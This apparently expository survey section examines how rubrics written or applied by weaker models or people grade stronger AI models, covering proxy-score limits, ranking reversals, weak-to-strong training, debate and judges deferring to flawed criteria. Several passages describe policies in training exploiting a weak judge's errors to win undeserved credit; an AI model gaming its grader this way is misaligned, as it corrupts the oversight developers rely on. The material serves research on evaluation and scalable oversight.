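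*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of better academic writing losing credit. The study removed one section from a high-quality published paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Under rubrics written by GPT-5.6, the model's section outscored the researchers' original every time. The researchers stand in for the stronger evaluated model here, because they write better papers than GPT-5.6 does. The study's early rubrics were long checklists of a paper's claims, methods and results, so they rewarded a section that summarised the whole paper. Experts leave most of this out on purpose, and they lost points for it. Judges without a rubric already preferred the model's section in 64% to 85% of comparisons, so the rubrics seem to have increased an existing bias towards the model's writing.

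Rubrics from general-purpose models also do poorly at telling strong answers apart. In a test by Chen and colleagues, the rankings from GPT-5.2's rubrics had a correlation of only 0.19 with the experts' rankings, and those from DeepSeek-V3.2's rubrics had a slightly negative correlation.

### How much a less accurate grader is worth

A developer who doesn't fully trust a cheap grader can have experts regrade a sample of the answers and correct for the grader's errors. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much expert work this method can save.

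For each answer, let $s$ be 1 if the answer is good and 0 if it is not, as an expert would determine. Let $\tilde{s}$ be the cheap grade, also 0 or 1, which is the proxy score. Let $b$ be the share of the evaluated model's answers that are good, and let $a$ be the share of answers on which the proxy score agrees with the truth. The theorem applies when

$$0.5 \le a \le b$$

If the grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds, even an unlimited supply of proxy scores helps no more than doubling the number of expert grades would.

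The proof starts from the best way to combine the two kinds of grade. With $N$ answers that have only a proxy score and $n$ answers that have both, a developer can estimate the model's true success rate as

$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

The first term is the average proxy score. The second estimates how far the proxy scores are off, and only more expert grades can make it more precise. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method does better than a weighted version of this estimate. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\tilde{s}$, unlimited proxy scores multiply the value of the expert grades by

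$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

An example illustrates why $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5 when $a \le b$. Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 answers are good and that the grader judges 80 of the 100 correctly. The most useful grader of this accuracy never passes a bad answer, so its 20 errors are all good answers that it fails. It passes 60 answers, all good, and fails 40, half of them good. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6.

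For a grader of this kind that is as accurate as the model, $\rho^2 = (2b-1)/(2b)$, so the factor is $2b$. It is 1.8 when both are right 90% of the time and approaches 2 only as both approach 100% accuracy. The full proof covers the other possible patterns of error and shows that none takes $\rho^2$ above 0.5. A developer with 500 expert grades can therefore get at most the precision of 1,000 expert grades, however many proxy scores they buy.

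High agreement doesn't guarantee even that much. If 90% of a model's answers are good, a grader that passes 90% of answers at random agrees with the truth 82% of the time but is worthless. In experiments with yes-or-no scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor stayed below two except when leading models graded the far weaker Llama-2-7B. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, it always stayed below two.

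Dorner and colleagues did not test rubrics, so applying their theorem to a rubric and a judge is an inference. The inference is legitimate because the theorem covers any yes-or-no proxy score, whatever process produces it. The all-must-pass rule gives such a score directly, and a weighted sum gives one if the developer sets a pass mark.

The condition is about the accuracy of the final grades, though, not the general ability of the author or the judge. The limit does not apply to an author who is worse than the model at the task if the author's rubric leads to grades that are right more often than the model's answers are. The theorem also concerns measuring a model's average performance on a random sample of questions, and does not cover what a model would learn if a developer trained it on the proxy scores.

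### When better models get lower scores

Many developers rank models by their proxy scores and never collect expert grades. Dorner and colleagues show that this can put the models in exactly the wrong order.

Suppose a grader marks answers to 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right, and every evaluated model answers those 80 questions correctly, along with some of the other 20. Every model then gets 80 points for the questions the grader got right. On the other 20, a model gets a point only when it answers incorrectly, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer and the grader has chosen it.

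| Model's true accuracy | Points where the grader is right | Points where the grader is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 10 | 90% |
| 95% | 80 | 5 | 85% |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 80% |

If $g$ is the grader's accuracy and $m$ is the model's, the score is $g + 1 - m$, so each one-point gain in the model's accuracy lowers its score by one point. A model that copied the grader's answers exactly would score 100%.

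The ranking reverses completely only under these conditions. With more than two options, a model and the grader can both be wrong but choose different answers, so fewer of the model's mistakes earn points. When Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, graded the ten best models on that test, their ranking was badly distorted but not fully reversed. The pattern of the grader's errors matters more than their number. A simulated grader that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, ranked the models almost perfectly.

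A weak author's errors are unlikely to be random. If its rubric requires 780 mEq because the author knows only the formula, every model that has learned about partial correction will fail that criterion. Such false criteria can reverse a ranking. Missing criteria usually do less harm, because they produce ties between models that differ only in ways the author doesn't know about.

### Tasks where checking is easier than doing

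Dorner and colleagues note that their limit doesn't hold when grading is much easier than the task itself. They also prove a more general limit. If the grader makes at least $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, where $\varepsilon$ is at most 1, it can multiply the value of expert grades by at most $2/\varepsilon$. A grader that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could therefore multiply that value by up to 20.

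Building a good timetable for a large school, for example, is very hard, but anyone can check that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. An author who could never build the timetable can write this criterion, and a small judge or an ordinary program can apply it. The criterion is just as accurate when the answer is far beyond the author's ability.

This works as long as the requirements are easy to state and easy to verify. It is harder to check whether the timetable spreads difficult subjects sensibly over the week, and an author who has never thought about that won't include it in the rubric. Many tasks have both kinds of requirement, so a weak author's rubric may cover one part of an answer very well and omit another.

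### Knowing what is wanted

An author may also know what an answer should achieve without being able to produce it. For example, the head of a school knows that one teacher cannot work on Fridays and that parents want sports in the afternoon. A scheduling model may be much better at building timetables, but it can't work out these facts through skill alone. The head is the authority on them, so a criterion that states them remains sound however capable the model becomes.

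The large gains from human rubrics in *RubricBench* probably come partly from this kind of knowledge. A client knows how the family lives better than the architect does, even though the architect is better at designing houses. In such cases, calling the rubric author weaker is misleading unless we specify at what.

But people often know what they want only in general terms. The patient with acidosis wants to recover without avoidable harm. Turning that wish into criteria about 150 mEq and potassium takes medical knowledge. The patient could write a criterion like "the treatment exposes the patient to no avoidable risk", which is correct and covers both dangers, but then the judge has to know what the risks are.

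A broad criterion can work well if the judge is more capable than the evaluated model. The author then supplies the aim, and the judge has the expertise to apply it. If the evaluated model is the most capable of the three, the judge may also fail to recognise the risk, and the criterion would then only appear to cover it. The author would need other help, such as amplification.

A rubric author can also be wrong about what it wants. The head teacher might ask for the shortest possible school day, then see a longer one with a proper lunch break and prefer it. A rubric written beforehand would be based on the first preference, so the longer day would get a lower score.

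Li and colleagues provide some evidence on how fully people need to spell out what they want. They had an agent based on Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks, including the tasks and grading criteria, that would be hard for current models. Lower scores therefore meant a better benchmark, if it passed quality checks. One benchmark tested whether a model can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism.

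| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1's score | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent chose its own topic) | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| One sentence on what to test | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and selected sources | 43.5 | 65.9 |

A detailed specification made a large difference, compared with a modest one from a single sentence. The people who wrote the specification did not build the benchmark, so they mostly contributed a clear idea of what was worth testing and how. However, they also chose the source material, which may account for part of the gain, and each benchmark had only ten tasks.

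### Learning criteria from expert work

Examples can show a rubric author what is wanted when nobody can put it into words. Li and colleagues used examples to repair the rubrics that ranked model writing above expert writing.

The method starts with general instructions for writing rubrics. A model follows these to write a rubric for each missing section, and a judge grades both the expert's original and a model's version. An optimizing model then receives the difference between the scores and the cases where the expert lost, and revises the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour. The wider gap has to come from real differences in quality rather than superficial signs that a model wrote the text. The instructions have a maximum length, so the optimizer can't keep adding requirements.

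On held-out papers, the original rubrics scored the experts 4.2 points below the model on average. After five rounds, the experts were 2.8 points ahead. The new rubrics rewarded sections that stayed within their purpose, selected what matters and were concise. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the rubrics, wrote the competing sections and judged both, so no stronger author was involved. Kimi-K2.6 revised the instructions. When Muse Spark 1.1 revised them instead, it struggled to find criteria that favoured the experts.

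To test whether the rubrics merely detected human writing, Li and colleagues applied them to human papers of different quality. The best papers scored 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's versions, middling ones 0.95 and poor ones 0.37. The lead shrank with quality, as expected if the rubrics measure quality, but even the poor papers scored higher, so the test doesn't rule out some preference for human style. The results also mean that a rubric author can't learn much from mediocre examples.

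A weak judge can go wrong even with good criteria. Li and colleagues had four judges use the learned rubrics to score human texts and texts by Muse Spark 1.1. The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored the model's stories 0.55 points above the human ones and its Wikipedia sections 0.39 points above. The three stronger judges favoured the human writing in both genres, and all four favoured it on academic papers. The reason may be that a weak judge can tell whether a section repeats the whole paper, but not whether a story keeps its author's voice.

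Li and colleagues then used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B as a writer, with a much larger model as the judge. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where human experts score 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The trained model had an advantage over the others because its training used rubrics like those in the test. But in small blind comparisons, the researchers preferred its writing to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 paper sections and 19 of 20 stories. They attribute the poor result on Wikipedia partly to a training judge that was still too weak for the task.

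The paper sections needed several rounds of new rubrics. After the first round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it trained on, above the human experts. On a second set, which the researchers aimed at its remaining faults, it scored 7.0, below the 10.4 it would have scored before training. The rubric author therefore had to keep comparing the model's current writing with the experts'.

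The method depends on the expert being better than the model. The optimizer searches for criteria under which the expert wins, and it would do the same if the model had become the better writer. Those criteria would then penalize the model's improvements, much as in the ranking reversal. Li and colleagues stop when the optimizer can no longer find a gap, which gives some protection. After that, expert examples can't show the rubric author which of two superhuman texts is better.

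### Weak labels and strong students

The best-known experiments on supervising a model with a weaker one used labels instead of rubrics. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on these labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, which gives its ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

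$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. The research group EleutherAI notes that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its flaws, recovers none of the gap.

The student can do better than its supervisor because it may already know how to do the task. If it already knows what makes a sentence grammatical, for example, it only needs to learn from the labels that the task is to judge grammar. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, with supervisors as weak as GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80% when training included an extra term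 that rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident predictions.

Students did much worse on the task most relevant to grading, which was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. On all the tasks, students also copied some of their supervisor's mistakes, although larger students copied fewer. Burns and colleagues warn that the problem may be harder with people as supervisors, because a future model may be very good at predicting what people would say, including where they would be wrong.

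These experiments are three years old, and others have since improved on the methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on the same kind of chat preferences with small open models. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days.

This does not show that weak supervision of preferences is solved. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but a second one failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, which can be calculated only with correct labels. A person supervising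 a superhuman model would not have that score to guide the search.

### Do weak rubrics behave like weak labels?

If a strong student can look past its supervisor's wrong labels, it might also look past a weak author's bad criteria. Whether it does depends on what kind of errors they are. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for a simple kind of student, one that fits the labels as closely as a fixed set of features allows. The supervisor's error $e$ has a part $e_{\parallel}$ that the student's features can express and a part $e_{\perp}$ that they can't. If $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, the two squared errors are

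$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + \|e_{\perp}\|^2 \qquad \text{student: } A + \|e_{\parallel}\|^2$$

The student inherits the errors it can express and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Li and Cai also prove that, without further assumptions, unlabelled data isn't enough to tell which supervisors are more useful to the student, so some correct labels are needed, though often not many.

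The same reasoning suggests that false criteria are especially harmful, although language models are not linear students and a rubric is not a set of labels. A weak model's wrong labels are partly haphazard, which makes them hard to learn, but a strong model can perfectly learn a simple false rule such as "Recommend the full calculated dose". A weak author who writes this criterion for every question of the same kind would probably do more damage than a weak labeller who made the same number of scattered mistakes.

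Missing criteria are closer to the hopeful case. If the rubric doesn't mention potassium, it doesn't directly discourage the model from using what it knows about potassium. But the other criteria can still displace that knowledge, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when their policy became less concise and less accurate while gaining points for completeness.

The training method also matters. Burns and colleagues trained the student on a fixed set of labels and did not study reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy can find responses that are graded too generously, so a strong policy has more opportunity to exploit a weak author's errors than a student trained on fixed labels.

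However, a rubric is much easier to correct than a set of labels, because an expert can read ten criteria and cross out the false one but would struggle to find errors spread over thousands of labels. The few correct labels that Li and Cai call for could also be used to test the rubric before training.

A direct test would be to train three copies of the same strong policy, one on a weak author's rubrics, one on the weak author's direct grades and one on experts' rubrics. Comparing the first two copies with the third would show which form of weak supervision comes closer to the results of expert rubrics.

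*EvoLM* provides related evidence that a weak judge can help train a rubric writer whose rubrics are useful to a stronger judge. The writer was trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. With its rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter judge chose the better answer 62.4% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench-2, compared with 39.7% with rubrics from an untrained writer. The gain varied greatly between judges and was only 3.4 points for OLMo-3-7B.

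### Weak critics

A weak model can also give advice that the stronger model is free to ignore. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the strong model revises its answer after reading a weak model's comments. The comments only have to point in a direction that isn't misleading, for instance by suggesting that a condition is missing.

The researchers ran this procedure up to 16 times per question and counted a question as solved if any final answer was correct. The table compares this with 16 answers from the strong model alone. For the last two columns, they reused a single critique for all 16 answers, where possible choosing one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse.

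| Test | Strong model alone | With weak critic | Helpful critique reused | Harmful critique reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 83.8% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 83.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.8% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 88.0% |

In the science results, the harmful critiques removed the whole gain, which suggests that a critique's content matters. On IFEval, even the harmful critiques left the model 10 points above its unaided score. Much of that improvement may come from having a second attempt, but the study did not test the strong model revising its answer without a critique.

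A critic that could solve only 40% of a set of 60 competition mathematics problems raised a stronger model's single-attempt score on them from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems.

The study also trains the strong model to answer as if it had received the critique. This raised average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. Average accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%. However, training uses a critique only if the revised answer is correct, and checking this requires knowing the right answer. Someone with only the weak critic could not apply that filter, so the training results are not evidence about weak supervision alone.

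It is in some ways safer to use a weak model as a critic than as a rubric author. The critic can respond to an approach it would never have produced itself. A strong model can also reject a bad comment, at least some of the time, whereas during training it loses points whenever it ignores a bad criterion.

Stronger models can also use a weak author's rubric as advice. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model writes criteria for a piece of writing, and much larger DeepSeek models use them to revise their drafts. Every model shown did better with the criteria than when answering directly. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's revised texts scored 0.864, 0.026 more than with human-curated rubrics. The small author had learned from 19,000 rubrics by a 32-billion-parameter model, so some of its skill came from a stronger one. Still, the models that used its criteria were far larger than either, and they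 benefited from the advice of an author that could not have written the texts itself.

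## When using the rubric amounts to trusting its author

A judge is instructed to apply the whole rubric, including any bad criterion that a model receiving the rubric as advice could ignore. The judge's grades may therefore measure little more than how well an answer fits the rubric author's idea of a good one. In that case, a developer who relies on the grades is relying on the author, and needs a separate reason to trust that author.

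### The argument in steps

1. The grade depends only on the judge's verdicts on the criteria and on a fixed rule for combining them.
2. The judge only executes the criteria. It decides whether the answer meets each one and adds no standard of its own.
3. The judge cannot tell whether the criteria are correct or complete, and nobody else checks them.
4. Apart from application errors, the grade is therefore whatever the author's standard implies.
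5. If the author has a blind spot or a bad aim, every grade inherits it, and nothing in the grading reveals it.

Suppose two authors write identical rubrics for the bicarbonate question that don't mention potassium. The first author doesn't know that bicarbonate lowers potassium. The second knows, but wants a particular model to do well and has noticed that this model never checks potassium. A judge that follows the rubric will give the same grades in both cases, however capable it is.

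The first premise is true by design when a program combines yes-or-no verdicts. The second and third are claims about how judges behave and what developers do, and both have exceptions.

### How much the criteria decide

Asgari and colleagues tested whether a grade's strictness comes from the rubric or the judge. They invented 12 cloud-computing environments, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. In one, anybody on the internet can read a container of payroll files, and the system keeps no log of who does. Each environment had two correct security reports and four with one flaw each: a missed problem, an invented one, a problem placed on the wrong resource, or an exaggerated risk. The judge was given the inventory, one report and the rubric, and a report had to meet every criterion to pass.

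For each environment, the researchers wrote one rubric with six criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another with twelve, working from the inventory alone. Three judges of different strength (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) applied both. Depending on the judge, 95.8% to 100% of correct reports passed under the researchers' criteria, compared with 0% to 4.2% under the model-written criteria. Across the whole study, changing the criteria while keeping the judge and reports fixed moved this pass rate from 2% to 100%, while changing the judge usually moved it by a few points.

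Most of Opus's criteria that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable public access. But when Opus judged the reports without a rubric, it passed every correct one, so its written criteria were far stricter than its own judgement. A developer who uses a rubric is therefore trusting what its author managed to write down, which can be much less reliable than the same author's direct grading.

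The judges differed widely only in the condition where the rubric left the standard open. There, they scored each report from 1 to 5 on three general qualities, and only reports with top marks passed. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

These results support the second premise for concrete criteria that a judge can check against a short inventory. All three judges come from one developer and applied such criteria almost without error. Weaker judges or vaguer criteria could give a different result.

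### Judges that do not follow the criteria

Some judges depart from the rubric they are given. In QEDBench, for example, the judges mostly applied their own standard of proof regardless of which rubric they had.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a direct test of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers reversed the meaning of criteria written by clinicians but left the answers unchanged, so the verdicts should have reversed too. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Reversing the answer instead of the criterion changed the verdict in 37.7% of cases. Another small model wrote the reversed versions, and some may not have been true opposites despite a manual check. Still, a judge like this applies the author's standard very imperfectly, and it doesn't protect against a bad author either, because its verdicts hardly depend on what the criterion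 requires.

A judge that knows the subject could offer some protection against a rubric author's mistakes. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped the reference answers to factual questions for wrong ones and had 13 judges grade by the reference they were given. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the level of guessing. The judges often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference exactly. Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure, and it is one when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken, but it also keeps a wrong reference from deciding the grade.

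Newer judges seem to offer less of this protection. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so it followed the wrong references almost as often as the right ones. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict followed the wrong references more often, but size alone made no consistent difference. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons first scored 85.2% with the wrong references, compared with 49.3% for a version that doesn't.

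A judge's resistance is also limited by its knowledge. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges first answered the question themselves and then used their answer as a reference. This made them better at spotting wrong answers when their own was right, but worse at judging when it was wrong.

### Small errors and training

Asgari and colleagues found that the choice of judge hardly matters, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy in training learned to exploit a weak judge much more than a strong one. The two studies measure different things, because Asgari and colleagues fixed the reports before any judge scored them, whereas a policy in training adapts to its judge.

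Even the small disagreements in the first study could matter under these conditions. Its three judges gave the same answer on about 97% to 98% of individual criteria. Suppose that a judge wrongly passes 2.5% of answers that fail a certain criterion, and that its errors are independent. If the policy writes 16 answers that all fail, the chance that at least one gets undeserved credit is

$$1 - 0.975^{16} \approx 0.33$$

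In a third of such cases, the training algorithm can reinforce a mistake. On a benchmark, the same error rate would appear as a difference of a few points.

The rubric author's standard largely determines the grades of existing answers, but during training the judge's errors can gradually replace that standard. This doesn't make the grading usefully independent of the author, because the policy then learns from a standard that neither the author nor the developer chose, which is worse than relying on a good author.

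### Testimony and verification

A judge accepts a criterion as testimony if its only reason for applying the criterion is that the author wrote it. It verifies the criterion if it can confirm for itself that a good answer should meet it. In the bicarbonate case, a judge that checks whether the answer gives a dose of 150 mEq is still taking the author's word that this dose is right. If the rubric also explains that rapid full correction has its own risks, a judge with some medical knowledge can confirm at least that part.

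Judges sometimes accept what they are told even when they could check it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this on technical standards for the internet, which newer documents regularly replace. The judge saw an answer that cited a replaced document, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, from which it could usually infer the replacement. In some conditions it also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had removed half of the record's entries, so for 24 faulty answers it wrongly implied that the cited document was still in force.

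| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record | Caught with the record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

A gap in a record of replacements resembles a missing criterion in a rubric, because in both cases the judge has to notice something that its official source leaves out. The results also show that the argument would work with a weaker third premise. These judges could see that something was wrong but deferred to the record anyway, and if a judge defers, the author's omission can still determine the grade.

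Shah and colleagues also let judges report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a conflict in 14 of the 24 cases, while the other judges rarely or never did. Developers could similarly let a judge dispute a criterion instead of only answering yes or no, although this may work only for some judges.

### When a weak judge can verify

Debate is a method of scalable oversight in which models argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when debate helps. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge hears only the proposer.

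The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with known answers. The score is again macro-F1, here calculated over correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, to see how often it had done its own checking.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
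|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, mainly through a drop of 7 to 10 points in how often judges accepted wrong solutions. In these pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic.

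*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case of each kind. In the first, a program had to build a tree (a branching structure of connected points) whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The judge had accepted a faulty program after trying only the sample inputs. The critic pointed out that the total for a tree with $n$ points is at least $2n-1$, so a tree with three points cannot have a total of 3. The judge worked out the bound for itself, traced the example and rejected the program. In the second case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and dismissed the objection.

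The critic's first statement accounted for all the gain, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. This is encouraging for rubrics, since a rubric's author also makes its case only once. It suggests that each criterion should come with something a weaker judge can work through, such as a short reason or an example of an answer that should fail.

But the study is limited evidence for verification. It covers only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show which condition matters more. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. More importantly, the judges in the three successful pairs scored within 3 points of the critic, so they would have done about as well by copying the critic's opinion. Checking would help more against a critic that tried to mislead the judge, but these critics were free to argue for whatever they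 believed.

### Why missing criteria are harder to find

A judge can verify only what the rubric contains. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in answer keys, which list all the acceptable answers to a question. The researchers added false entries to some keys and removed correct entries from others, then had models review them. The models detected the false entries six to seven times as often as the omissions. With false alarms on intact keys subtracted, the detection rates were 30% for false entries and 9% for omissions, and the 9% is not clearly above zero.

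Chen and colleagues explain that a reviewer can read and challenge a false entry, but has to redo the author's work to find a missing one. This is a particular problem for a reviewer weaker than the author. Someone who has never heard that bicarbonate lowers potassium could confirm it in a textbook within minutes if the rubric mentioned it, but otherwise wouldn't know to look. Reviewers who can only strike out entries make this worse, because they remove false entries, and sometimes sound ones, but never add missing ones.

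Judges have the same difficulty with answers. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found models poor at noticing passages deleted from poems, number sequences and code. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge designs on medical notes based on consultation transcripts. The judges scored a flawed note below its intact version in 79% to 94% of cases when something had been added or altered, but in 50% to 63% when something had been omitted. Guessing would give 50%.

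Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped detect omissions, while different wording and repeated votes did not help much. One method of this kind flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of intact notes. A more cautious method flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively.

A good reason to use a rubric is that it lists what an answer should contain, so a grader can find omissions by checking for each item instead of working out what is missing. To find omissions in the rubric the same way, a reviewer would need a second list of what the rubric should contain, and someone would have to write that list too.

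The gap between how often reviewers catch errors and how often they catch omissions may be smaller for people than for models. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions in notes about as often as errors. But those physicians knew what a medical note should contain, and a reviewer who knows less than the rubric's author may not have that advantage.

### Why self-review does not help

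The easiest check is to have a model look for gaps and ambiguities in the rubric. Asgari and colleagues had models do this for four rounds, starting from two rubrics. The researchers wrote the first themselves. A model drafted the second, and Opus revised it after seeing 36 reports, each labeled with whether it should pass. From these labels, Opus learned to drop the needless demands and to add an open criterion, which is that the report must mention every other real weakness in the inventory.

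To test this criterion, the researchers added one more weakness to each inventory. The rubric authors and revisers never saw this added weakness. A report that did not mention it should fail.

| Reviser | Correct reports passed, researchers' rubric | Unanticipated omissions caught, label-taught rubric |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 97% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 6% | 25% |
| Opus, second run | 11% | 8% |
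| Sonnet | 64% | 25% |
| Haiku | 6% | 67% |

The revisers made the first rubric too strict, mainly by demanding advice on how to fix each problem. In the second rubric, Opus deleted the open criterion in nearly every environment, in one case calling it "the vague completeness check". Sonnet replaced the criterion with a list of the items it expected. Haiku kept the criterion, but in several environments added an instruction to answer yes unless a named item was missing.

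The models removed many useful criteria but few harmful ones. Of the 186 criteria they deleted, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other criterion caught, and only 2 had failed a correct report. When Opus could only delete or merge criteria, neither measure fell.

Tests that the model wrote for itself did not reveal the problem. In another experiment, a judge's verdicts matched the ones the model intended on at least 71 of 72 test reports, but the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports. The model had written its example answers to the same mistaken standard as its criteria.

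### Checks that do not depend on the author

People who review a rubric mainly find criteria that are false or unnecessary. A security analyst, for example, would quickly notice a criterion requiring advice on repairs that nobody had asked for. Reviewers who know something the author doesn't can also add criteria, but it is better if they write down what they would look for before they read the rubric, because a well-organised list may seem complete even when it isn't.

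Answers with trusted labels can reveal both kinds of fault. A rubric probably contains a false or needless criterion if it fails an answer known to be correct, and it may lack a necessary criterion if it passes an answer known to be flawed. Whoever labels the answers must be able to recognise a good one but doesn't need to know how to write criteria. In the security experiment, the 36 labels raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to more than 80%, and every flawed report caught before was still caught.

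Even one correct answer can help identify bad rubrics. Chen and colleagues had models write test suites for programming problems, which serve the same purpose as rubrics. Most suites required things the problem did not, and on average they rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs, depending on the model. The researchers discarded every suite that rejected a single program known to be correct. The remaining suites rejected at most 5% of other correct programs, or somewhat more when those programs came from less similar models. But only 5% to 39% of the suites remained.

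*PReMISE* (2026) uses human comparisons between pairs of answers rather than pass-or-fail labels. It treats one judge with two rubrics as two evaluators, tests each against human preferences, and edits the rubric where they disagree.

Labels can also control later revisions. Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed report equally among the criteria that failed it. If the judge answers no to the set of criteria $F_i$ on report $i$, each criterion in the set receives a share of

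$$\frac{1}{|F_i|}$$

This is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among its contributors. A criterion's share counts as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct. Suppose that criteria A and B both fail one flawed report, and A alone fails a second flawed report. A gets 1.5 reports of credit and B gets 0.5. Deleting B would change no verdict, while deleting A would let the second report pass.

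One gate, or rule for accepting changes, blocks any deletion that would lose such a unique catch and any new criterion that fails a correct report. Alone, it still let revisers delete the open criterion, because only one labelled report in each environment could show its value. A second gate protects every criterion that came from a person or from labels. Together, the two gates kept nine of ten series of revisions within 5 points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet had reworded the open criterion so thoroughly that the gates treated it as new.

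An open-ended criterion is meant to cover what the rubric leaves out, but it depends on the judge to notice what is missing. In the security experiment, judges with the open criterion caught 92% to 100% of the unanticipated omissions, while the researchers' six criteria caught none. These judges could compare each report with a short inventory. Fox and colleagues' judges had to work out what was missing from a long transcript, and they did little better than guessing.

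An open-ended criterion also cannot undo a false one when an answer must satisfy every criterion. An open-ended criterion can make the judge more suspicious in general, as the warning in Shah and colleagues' test did. Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrongly reported that an updated document had been replaced when it was given only the incomplete record, but it did so in 6 of 48 cases when the warning was added.

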